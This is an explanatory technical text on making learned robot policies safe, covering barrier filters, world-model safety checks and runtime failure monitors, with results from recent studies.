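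### When stopping is unsafe

A fallback controller that simply stops a walking humanoid could make it fall onto the person the filter was meant to protect. A plane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback controller can instead fly in a circle known to be clear, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. A humanoid likewise needs to end in a state it can sustain, such as standing balanced on both feet.

A simplified model treats the robot as a single mass at height $z$ on a weightless leg, moving forward at speed $v$. To come to rest over its next foothold, the robot must place its foot a distance $v\sqrt{z/g}$ ahead of the mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 0.8 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, this distance is about 0.29 metres. The robot therefore needs a clear patch of floor there and enough time to swing its leg forward.

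If a toddler is sitting on that patch, the robot cannot stop safely in one step, and the filter should have slowed it earlier. The limit on walking speed should therefore depend on where the robot can put its feet as well as on its distance from people. An emergency button that cuts the power is a sensible safeguard for many robot arms, but it would make a standing humanoid collapse, because its motors must work continuously to keep it upright.

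### Building the limits into the policy

A filter that runs after the policy usually corrects one command at a time. If it changes the second action in a chunk, the policy cannot adjust the other actions to match. To avoid this, researchers have tried either correcting the whole chunk while the policy is generating it or training the policy with the limits in place.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* applies the first approach to the VLA π0.5. After each of the policy's ten generation steps, a program adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper would go. If a predicted position is too close to an obstacle, the program finds the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies a barrier condition at every position. The policy then continues from the corrected chunk, so it can adapt the rest of the movement.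 Each correction takes less than a millisecond to compute.

The researchers compared this with AEGIS, a barrier filter that corrects each finished action, on simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles.

| | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Filter after the policy | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Guidance during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

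Either safeguard is far better than none. Guidance prevented somewhat more collisions than the filter, but its main advantage was that the robot could still complete its tasks, especially long ones, where it had to pass the same obstacles repeatedly. The robot also took about 14% more time steps on average.

The robot still collided in about one in six attempts, despite the barrier condition. The condition covered only the gripper, modeled as an ellipsoid, so the forearm could still hit things. On one task, the simplified shapes seem to have left too little clearance, and guidance avoided collisions in 46% of attempts, compared with 78% for the filter. Both methods received exact obstacle positions from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate them, so these rates are probably optimistic.

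*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits on joint positions and speeds during both generation and training. Whenever a generation step would take the chunk beyond a limit, it shortens the step to end exactly at the limit, without changing its direction. Because the same operation runs during training, the network can learn to choose directions in which steps do not need shortening.

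π0.5 did not learn to stay within the limits from ordinary training. The researchers set the limits at the largest and smallest values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration satisfied them, but an unmodified π0.5 kept within the position limits in only 51.4% of executed steps. Many of these violations may have been harmless, since even a joint that moved slightly beyond its recorded range would count as a violation.

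With *ActSafeGuard*, every step satisfied the limits, and the average success rate on four simulated tasks was 80.3% with position limits and 81.5% with speed limits added. π0.5 without limits succeeded in 75.3% of attempts. Clipping the finished actions also satisfied every limit, and succeeded in 77.3% of attempts with position limits and 76.8% with speed limits added. With a second policy, *ActSafeGuard* was one to three percentage points better than clipping and no better than having no limits. For plain joint limits, an engineer who cannot retrain the policy can therefore clip its actions and get a success rate only slightly lower than with *ActSafeGuard*. The tests on a real robot had five attempts per task, which is too few to show which method works better.

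The network needs a training signal from the limits if it trains with them in place. When Ma and colleagues kept the shortening but blocked the part of the signal that passes through it, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%. On another task, with position limits alone, success fell only from 97% to 95%.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the filter after training. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation while a barrier filter corrects the policy's actions. The reward falls whenever the policy proposes an action that violates the barrier condition or differs from the corrected one, so the policy learns to propose actions that the filter would not change.

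They tested the method on a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with both the filter and the penalty reached the goal in 99.0% of layouts when the filter stayed on and 92.7% when it was removed. A policy trained with the filter but no penalty reached the goal in 98.8% with the filter and only 38.7% without it, because it had relied on the filter to correct its mistakes instead of learning to avoid them. A policy trained with a filter may therefore be unsafe without one.

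When the policies ran without a filter, most of the benefit came from the penalty, since training with the penalty alone gave a 91.9% success rate. Including the filter in training mattered more when the researchers disturbed the robot's motion. Still running without a filter, policies then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts after training with both and in 87.6% after training with the penalty alone.

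Yang and colleagues also ran their policies on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, without a runtime filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but when it ran a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. These runs show that the training can carry over to hardware, but the researchers do not report the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown.

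They left out the runtime filter partly because noisy estimates of the robot's state make one hard to use on hardware. That is a fair reason for a humanoid climbing stairs by feel, but a weaker one for an arm with a reliable distance sensor, because removing the filter in the navigation test raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. If the engineer can train the policy, it is usually best near people to train it with the barrier and keep the filter. The filter will then intervene less, and the number of interventions is a useful measure of how well the training worked.

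### How filters fail

A filter can enforce its condition perfectly and still let the arm hit someone if its estimate of the person's position is wrong. If the sensors place the person 10 centimetres farther away than they are, the filter in the earlier example would let the arm approach to about 10 centimetres instead of 20. $h$ would still be positive throughout the filter's log, so an engineer could find the error only by comparing the log with a separate measurement.

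Errors in the predicted motion have a similar effect. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) show in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that a barrier filter keeps the robot within a relaxed version of the safe set under disturbances. If a disturbance pushes the arm in the example towards the person at up to 0.1 metres per second, the arm can end up 5 centimetres closer to the person than the 20-centimetre limit allows. Engineers can allow for both kinds of error by enlarging the margin if they know how big the errors can get.

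Sometimes no available command satisfies the condition. The example assumed that the person stands still. If they are half a metre away and walking towards the arm at 1.5 metres per second, the condition requires the arm to retreat at 0.9 metres per second, which is impossible if it can retreat at only 0.5. Two limits can also conflict, for instance when there is a person on one side of the arm and a hot pan on the other. The solver then reports that the problem has no solution, and a badly written program might repeat the last command. Designers should decide in advance what the robot does in this case, such as braking as hard as possible or giving up the less important limit first.

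Oscillation is easier to notice, because the robot shakes or repeatedly starts and stops. In a Simplex system, the policy moves the robot towards the limit, the fallback controller moves it back, and the policy immediately moves it towards the limit again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out the motors. A common remedy is to keep the fallback controller active until the robot is well clear of the limit, or until a person allows the policy to resume.

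A robot can also get stuck without oscillating. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that barrier filters can create unintended resting points. Suppose the cup's destination is directly behind a kettle, and the policy keeps commanding the arm straight towards it. The filter removes the forward motion, and the command contains no sideways motion to take the arm around the kettle. In the log, movement commands continue while the arm stands still. Making the smallest change to each command does not get the arm past the kettle, so the robot needs a new path from a planner or from guidance over the whole chunk.

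Excessive caution causes no alarms or accidents, so engineers may overlook it. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the example filter would start slowing an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second when it was 2.2 metres from a person, so in a small kitchen it could be slowing the arm nearly all the time. Reachability can be just as cautious if the designer assumes that people will move in the worst possible way. Engineers can detect the problem by recording how often the filter acts, how much it changes the commands, and how far the robot is from its limits at the time. Experience with Auto GCAS suggests that excessive caution can also reduce safety, because people may switch off a safeguard that keeps interfering.

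Some tasks require the contact that the filter prevents. A robot that must stay 20 centimetres from people can't hand anyone a cup. For a handover, the designer could replace the distance limit with limits on speed and force. But then another part of the system has to decide when a handover is taking place, and if it is wrong, the robot may touch someone who was only walking past. Force is also harder to predict than distance, because it can rise from zero to a harmful level within milliseconds of contact and depends on how stiff the objects are. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, finds that formal guarantees are still weak for long tasks with a lot of contact. Much of housework fits that description, so a designer should also limit the harm that contact can do, with a light arm, soft coverings and weak motors.

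## Predicting an outcome before acting

An engineer can write an inequality that keeps a robot's arm at least 20 centimetres from a person, but a rule against spilling milk is much harder to write as a formula. Whether the milk spills depends on how full the cup is, how far it tilts and how fast it has been moving, and the cameras may not show the milk in the cup at all. Because a spill is easy to recognise in a picture, engineers can train a world model to predict the result of an action and a second model to recognise bad results.

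### How a world model checks an action

Suppose the policy proposes a chunk of actions that swings the cup past the kettle. An encoder network compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers that describes the current scene. The world model uses this description and the proposed actions to predict the scene after the arm has moved. A risk model then scores the risk of the predicted scene. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk. Otherwise, a program stops the robot or replaces the chunk, for instance with a slow retreat. If the policy can propose several chunks, the program can repeat the prediction for each and choose the one with the lowest predicted risk.

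Some world models predict images. A person can judge whether a predicted image is plausible, but the model uses much of its computation on details irrelevant to risk, such as the pattern of the floor tiles. Other world models predict only the numbers that the encoder would produce from the future images. This usually takes less computation, but a person can't interpret the numbers, and the encoder may have left out something important, such as the level of the milk.

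### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply reachability inside a world model that predicts these internal, or "latent", states. They label images as safe or failed and train a classifier $\ell(z)$, which is positive when the internal state $z$ is safe and negative when a failure has happened. They then train a value function that satisfies

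$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is negative if a failure has already happened or if every available action leads to one. When an arm yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, there is a moment when nothing has fallen out but nothing can prevent the spill. At that moment $\ell$ is still positive and $V$ is already negative.

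A grid cannot cover states made of hundreds of numbers, so the researchers approximated $V$ with reinforcement learning inside the world model. This training required no more real spills and also produced a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest value. While the robot works, the filter predicts one step ahead and switches to the fallback policy if the value drops below a small threshold.

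In one simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In a failed 28-step sequence, the classifier detected the failure only at the last step, while the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. Another filter, which estimated the probability of failure, reduced failures to 22% at its stricter setting, but the robot then left 70% of attempts unfinished.

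The researchers also tested a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. The policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end because its demonstrations used a bag that was secretly sealed. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 and lost a single sweet in three of those, though 15 attempts is a small sample. The filter did not interfere with a second policy that already lifted the bag properly.

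The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treated the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model had not learned how they move. A kitchen robot could similarly recognise a paper cup as a cup but fail to predict that it will buckle.

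### Errors that a search exploits

Using the value function to search for the best action tends to select actions whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose 100 possible actions each have a 20% chance of causing a spill, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 7.5% on average, so that action will appear fairly safe even though its actual risk is 20%. Considering more actions makes the problem worse.

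*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data never showed the car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction could treat the forbidden region as an escape route.

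Their successor to the latent safety filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. The networks tend to agree about situations that resemble their training data and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. If $u$ is the disagreement and $\epsilon$ is a threshold, UNISafe replaces the classifier with

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

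where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative when the classifier recognises a failure or when the networks disagree too much. Because the value function trains on it, the filter steers the robot away before it reaches a situation that the model cannot predict.

UNISafe's ability to recognise unsafe states depends on the threshold $\epsilon$. In a test with the car, it recognised 95% of them when the researchers set $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings, but only 43% when they raised it by 0.3. Recognition also depends on the networks evaluating the state and the action together. A detector that used only the predicted state recognised 56% of the unsafe states, because false predictions often look normal.

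The researchers then compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

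UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the older filter, but it overrode the policy five times as often and still failed in one in five attempts. Its networks can agree on a wrong prediction because they all learned from the same recordings. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, and do not guarantee that the whole filter is safe.

### What prediction adds

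A world-action model already predicts both actions and the scene, so it can check its own proposals. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The model proposes a chunk of 16 commands, then runs again with those commands fixed to generate only one image per camera, showing the scene at the end of the chunk. A much smaller network, Safe-Guard, estimates the risk from the current images, the joint readings, the commands and the predicted images. If the risk is too high, the arm retreats towards the start of the last accepted chunk and the model tries again. The robot stops after three rejections in a row.

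To find out how much prediction contributes, the researchers retrained the same Safe-Guard design with different images of the future. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hazardous chunks caught and the share of safe chunks allowed through. Random guessing scores 50%. These are the results on 1,600 chunks that the policy itself proposed:

| Image of the future | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
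|---|---|---|
| None, current views only | 80.2% | 0 ms |
| Generated alongside the policy's actions | 81.1% | 0 ms |
| From a separate world model | 83.0% | 31 ms |
| From the policy's network, with the chunk fixed | 85.3% | 29 ms |
| From a larger video model | 87.2% | 640 ms |
| From the simulator | 89.9% | not applicable |

The current images, joint readings, commands and risk network design stayed the same throughout, so the comparison isolates the value of the predicted image. The policy's own prediction added 5.1 percentage points to balanced accuracy, about half of the 9.7 points that the simulator's image added. Better prediction could therefore help, but even with the simulator's image, balanced accuracy was only 90%. The remaining errors must have another source, such as the risk network or events that an image of the final moment does not show.

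The image generated alongside the actions was almost useless, probably because the network produced it before the actions were final. A designer who wants a world-action model to check itself should therefore plan for the second run.

Prediction helped most with drops and slips. On a separate set of recordings, it raised balanced accuracy from 79.6% to 87.5% for these hazards, but only from 88.4% to 91.0% for unwanted contact. Commands largely determine where the arm will go, but they don't show whether a grip will hold.

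The benefit carried over to complete tasks. In 400 simulated trials, a hazard occurred in 27.0% with the policy alone, 16.8% with a check that used only current views, and 10.8% with the full check. Both checks rejected about the same share of chunks, so rejecting more chunks does not explain the full check's better result. The policy's success rate rose slightly, from 78.5% to 81.3%. On a real arm, in 60 runs with staged hazards such as a bottle in the way, there were 43, 13 and 6 hazards, in the same order. The check without prediction therefore provides most of the protection, and adding prediction removes just over a third of the remaining hazards in simulation and just over half on the real arm.

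### Recognising a failure and forecasting one

A robot can notice some failures, such as a cup lying on its side, without a world model. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parts for present and future failures. A detector scores the current camera images. A predictor takes the detector's internal description of the scene and the proposed actions, predicts what that description will be up to ten control steps later, and passes the prediction to the detector's scoring network. Either part can raise an alarm. If the cup is still upright but the next chunk of actions opens the gripper too high above the table, only the predictor can raise an alarm before the release.

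The researchers scored the detector and the predictor on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards early alarms and penalises false ones. Across four combinations of policy and simulated tasks, the detector scored between 0.63 and 0.75, and the predictor scored at most 0.014 higher. Together they scored 0.012 to 0.030 higher than the detector alone. The main gain was earlier alarms. With one policy, the first alarm in a failed attempt came, on average, 33% of the way through instead of 45%.

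The small difference may come from how Liu and colleagues trained the detector. In every failed recording, the target risk rises steadily from the first image to the last, so the detector can learn early signs of failure as well as failure itself. The predictor does use the proposed actions, since its score fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when the researchers substituted actions from another attempt at the same task.

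ReAP's results also suggest which internal states are worth predicting. The predictor scored 0.683 with an encoder trained to separate failed attempts from successful ones, and 0.644 with compressed general-purpose image features. It scored only 0.493 when the researchers trained it to match the future state but not to score risk. A world model that is accurate on average can still miss the few details that determine whether a task fails.

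The detector takes about 10 milliseconds and does not have to wait for the policy. The predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, where its balanced accuracy averaged 80% over three tasks. These trials are evidence that ReAP can forecast failures, but they did not test whether it can prevent them, because its alarms did not change the robot's movements.

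### Danger and rare data

Sinha and colleagues note that people who collect robot data mostly record successes. A world model therefore has few dangerous events to learn from and may be least reliable in dangerous situations, when the robot needs its predictions.

The experiments partly support this objection. When Shan and colleagues left one kind of hazard out of the training data, Safe-Guard caught 61% of those hazards on average, compared with about 84% when it had trained on all kinds. On four tasks absent from its training data, it reduced the share of hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%, which is useful but a smaller reduction than on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, ReAP outperformed the best older monitor by less than the variation between runs.

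But researchers can create training examples of events that are rare in daily life. Nakamura and colleagues spilled sweets on purpose. Shan and colleagues wrote a program that alters successful demonstrations, for example by lowering the gripper into the table or loosening it while it carries something. The program runs each altered chunk and labels it according to the contacts and falls that follow. It produces about 1,000 labelled recordings every two and a half hours, nearly all in simulation. For spills, drops and collisions with furniture, the objection is therefore mainly about the effort of collecting data.

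Simulation does not entirely replace recordings from the real arm. In the 60 staged runs on that arm, hazards occurred in 25 when Safe-Guard had trained only in simulation, 23 when it had trained only on the arm's 196 recordings, and 6 when it had trained on both.

The objection is much stronger for injuries to people, which nobody can stage on a real robot, and for unanticipated hazards. Only 126 of the 7,392 hazardous recordings involved a sharp object near a person's hand or an animal, and Shan and colleagues call their results for this group preliminary. UNISafe offers some protection against unanticipated hazards because it treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. But a household robot constantly encounters harmless unfamiliar objects, and UNISafe overrode 38% of actions even in a simulation with three blocks.

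General-purpose models may fill part of the gap. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples. On unfamiliar tasks it caught 43 of 57 hazards, while Safe-Guard caught 36. But it also flagged 27% of the safe chunks, while Safe-Guard flagged 9%. The general models in this test typically took 21 to 48 seconds per answer, so they could review an unusual movement while the robot waits, but not every chunk.

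### One network as policy and checker

WAtcher uses the same network to propose an action and predict its result. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that if this network cannot predict a hazard, it may propose the dangerous action and the safety check may accept it. For example, a network trained on cups with lids might propose tilting an open cup of milk and predict that the milk will stay inside. Safe-Guard, a separate network that also processes the current images, might still reject the movement, but the predicted image would count as evidence that the movement is safe.

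A separate world model does not automatically avoid the policy's blind spots. The one that Shan and colleagues tested was less accurate than the policy's own network, even after three times as much training. That result supports sharing a network if average accuracy is the only concern. It provides little evidence about shared blind spots, because the separate model started from a copy of the policy's video network and learned from the same demonstrations. A better test would use a predictor trained on different data and count the dangerous actions that the policy proposes and the predictor misses.

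Some world-action models cannot check their own actions by predicting the outcomes. In the standard version of Fast-WAM, for example, the predicted images do not depend on the actions, so the model would predict the same future for every action chunk. The researchers had to use a variant whose predicted images do depend on the actions.

A designer can use a geometric collision check alongside a learned predictor because the two have different weaknesses. In a simulated comparison, when the robot used a geometric check with exact object shapes, the first hazard was a contact in 11 trials and a drop or slip in 49. With Safe-Guard, the learned predictor, the counts were 14 and 25. With both, they were 9 and 27, only slightly better than with Safe-Guard alone. Adding the geometric check is more useful in a kitchen with unfamiliar objects, where Safe-Guard is less reliable, provided that the robot's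 sensors can measure the objects' shapes accurately.

### When prediction is worth its delay

WAtcher needs 29 milliseconds per chunk to predict the images and 3 to score them. A simulated trial had 24 chunks on average, so the checks took about 0.8 seconds. Retreats took 1.8 seconds per trial, and most were unnecessary, because nearly four in five rejected chunks would have been harmless. Reducing false alarms could therefore save more time than speeding up the world model. The larger video model would add about 15 seconds per trial and raise balanced accuracy by about two percentage points.

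For the robot carrying milk, prediction is most useful just before it lifts, tilts or releases the cup. The result depends on the grip and the liquid as well as the arm's path, it appears within about a second, and the robot cannot undo a spill. A delay of 32 milliseconds matters little when the robot can hold the cup still while it waits. The designer also has to choose carefully how the robot responds to a rejected chunk, since a quick retreat with a full cup could cause the spill that the check was meant to prevent.

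Prediction is less useful when the robot moves an empty gripper over a clear worktop, where a distance check is enough. It is also a poor way to protect someone who walks in, because the person may move in a way that couldn't be predicted from earlier images, while a distance sensor can react to the movement itself. Prediction is also too slow to help when a cup is already slipping.

Predicting the outcome a second ahead would not stop the robot from leaving the milk on the power strip either, because the predicted image would show an upright cup with nothing spilled.

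## Detecting that the policy is failing

A world model can predict whether the next movement will spill a cup of milk, but some failures consist only of harmless movements. For example, a robot may close its gripper beside the cup, lift the empty gripper, and repeat this until someone stops it. A runtime monitor can catch such failures because it tracks the whole attempt. Most monitors compute a score that should rise as failure becomes more likely, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

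### Disagreement between action chunks

When a robot executes only the first eight actions of each 16-action chunk, the last eight cover the same period as the first eight of the next chunk. If these overlapping predictions switch from passing the kettle on the left to passing it on the right and then back to the left, the policy is probably failing.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called Sentinel that measures this disagreement with a score named STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. Simply subtracting one chunk from the next could mislead, because a policy that starts from random noise can produce different but equally good motions. A program therefore samples a whole batch of chunks each time and compares the batches. If half of each batch goes left and half goes right, the distance between the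 batches is close to zero. If the old batch all went left and the new one all goes right, the distance is large. The score is the running total of these distances:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\ \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk, and $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. The old batch's prediction for the overlapping period is $\bar{\pi}$, the new batch's is $\tilde{\pi}$, and $\hat{D}$ is a statistical distance between them. Because the distances add up, slight but constant jitter can also raise an alarm.

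Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, found that STAC with 32 samples was too slow to run live on the large policies they tested. Their own score needs less computation because it compares only the chunks that the policy has already produced. It averages the differences in planned gripper position where the chunks overlap, then divides by how far the gripper moves during the overlap. A one-centimetre disagreement scores 0.1 if the gripper moves ten centimetres, but 1 if it moves one centimetre, where precision probably matters more. They then smooth the score so that one change of plan does not raise an alarm.

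### Internal activations and unfamiliar scenes

A policy can also fail while its chunks agree, so *VLA-FAIL* has a second score based on the policy's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes between the images and the actions. Before deployment, a program runs the policy on its training data and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations in the last layer. At run time it measures how far the current activations $f$ are from that pattern:

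$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu).$$

For a single activation, this score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an activation of 16 scores 9. For many activations, it also uses the covariance to account for activations that normally rise and fall together. Computing both scores added only one to three milliseconds per chunk.

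An unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Agia changed the size of the box. The policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but three monitors that detect unfamiliar observations raised an alarm in every successful attempt. STAC raised an alarm in only 7% of them.

Engineers who have recordings of failures can train a detector on the activations instead. But a failed recording consists mostly of normal actions. If a robot carries a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, labelling every moment as "failure" trains the detector to treat carrying carrots as a sign of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two training rules. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run, wherever those scores occur. Within a failed run, the average score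 after the sharpest jump must exceed the average before it.

The method doesn't require anyone to mark when each run went wrong, yet the sharpest jump came, on average, at almost the same point as the start of failure that GPT-5.2 identified in the videos. Its balanced accuracy was also about 19 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained with the failure label on every moment.

### Lack of progress

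A robot that repeats the same failed grasp may produce consistent chunks in a familiar scene, but it makes no progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress from the policy's activations. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the share of time remaining, which is $1 - t/T$ at time $t$ in a demonstration of length $T$. Linear regression then finds a weighted sum of the activations that predicts this share. At run time, the score is

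$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right),$$

where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the predicted share remaining and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If fetching the milk usually takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after ten. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. The probe needs no recordings of failures and takes 0.026 milliseconds. Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge progress, takes about 550.

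The score also rises with time whenever the estimate stands still, so some of its success may come from simply tracking elapsed time. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) report a set of simulated tasks in which every failed run lasted until the time limit. Elapsed time alone identified all the failures, with about 10% false alarms. When they cut all the runs to the length of the shortest one, elapsed time did no better than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not compare their probe with elapsed time alone. Designers should make that comparison, because a simple time limit may detect many of the same failures.

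### A vision-language model as judge

Sentinel runs a vision-language model alongside STAC. The model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds per output on average, which is fast enough when a robot is stuck in front of a cupboard but too slow when it is about to drop a cup.

Accuracy is a bigger concern. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where the outcome depended on contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to predict success, which would cause a monitor to miss failures. Longer reasoning did not correct this tendency,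 and cropping the images to the relevant area improved the best model by only about two points.

Models can also report contact that never happened. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), some models reported an attempted grasp more than half the time when the gripper had touched nothing. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But a video may not show whether a peg is fully in its hole, and a better model cannot recover what the camera missed, though a force sensor might detect it.

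### Setting the threshold

Engineers often set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. Suppose they record 99 successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of future ones. They take the highest score from each run, because a single score above the threshold raises an alarm, and set the threshold to the 95th smallest of those 99 scores.

If the next successful run is like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if that score is among the top five. In general, with $n$ runs and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest. With 19 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the largest score, which *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World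 Modeling* (2026) uses. With ten runs, the number Agia had for a test on a real robot, even the largest score only guarantees a false alarm rate of at most about 9%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, but would catch only about 5% of failures. Agia notes that a guarantee about catching failures would also require recordings of failed runs. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of recordings, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low.

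The guarantee also depends on future runs being like the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why they often are not, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot. For example, if the threshold was set using runs with a new gripper in an empty kitchen, the guarantee does not cover runs with a worn gripper in a crowded kitchen.

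Some monitors vary the threshold during the run. Park and colleagues set it higher in the middle of a task, where successful runs differ most. Compared with a constant threshold, this raised balanced accuracy on familiar tasks from 73% to 89% with the policy π0, but it made almost no difference with another policy, OpenVLA. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold, which prevents false alarms from momentary spikes but adds a short delay.

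### Why a better policy makes alarms less credible

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful tasks. If the robot fails 10% of the time, 1,000 tasks include 100 failures, and the monitor catches 80. It also raises about 45 false alarms in the 900 successes, so 64% of its alarms are real.

Suppose that engineers improve the policy until it fails only 1% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, the monitor catches eight of the ten failures and raises about 50 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms are real. The monitor is as good as before, but there are fewer failures to find. At 50 tasks a day, the household would get two or three false alarms every day and a real one about every two and a half days. People may well start to ignore the alarms.

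To make 64% of the alarms real again, the engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.45% while still catching 80% of failures. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction takes at least 219 successful runs. The engineers must then recalibrate the monitor as the policy improves, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

A second monitor can help, depending on how the designer combines the two. If both have the rates above, their errors are independent and the failure rate is 1%, a robot that responds only when both raise an alarm catches just 64% of failures, but 72% of the alarms it responds to are real. Responding when either raises an alarm catches 96% of failures, but only 9% of the alarms are real. Sentinel responds to either monitor, which suits a robot that fails often or one whose response to an alarm disrupts its work little, such as pausing to take another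 picture.

These calculations matter when reading test results because researchers usually test monitors on runs that fail far more often than a useful robot's would. Half of the runs failed in both Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests and Agia's test on a real robot.

### Matching the monitor to the policy

SafeContract, the monitoring toolkit in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, uses only the commands a policy sends to the motors. The study tested it in simulation on three types of policy. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a learned list, Diffusion Policy produces a chunk of actions by removing noise, and ACT outputs a whole chunk directly. For each of three measurements, the table gives the AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

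| Measurement | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often joint commands change sign | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Jerk is a good signal of failure for VQ-BeT, which jumps between entries in its list of action codes, but useless for Diffusion Policy, whose motion is smooth even when it is wrong. Both policies did the same task, pushing a T-shaped block, so this comparison is fairly convincing. ACT did a different task, with two arms, so its numbers may reflect the task as much as the policy. Because each measurement covers a whole run, the results do not show how early any of them would give a warning.

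Speed violations predicted failure poorly with every policy, so a log with few violations is poor evidence that the policy is succeeding at its task. A speed limit is still worth enforcing because it protects people whether or not the task succeeds.

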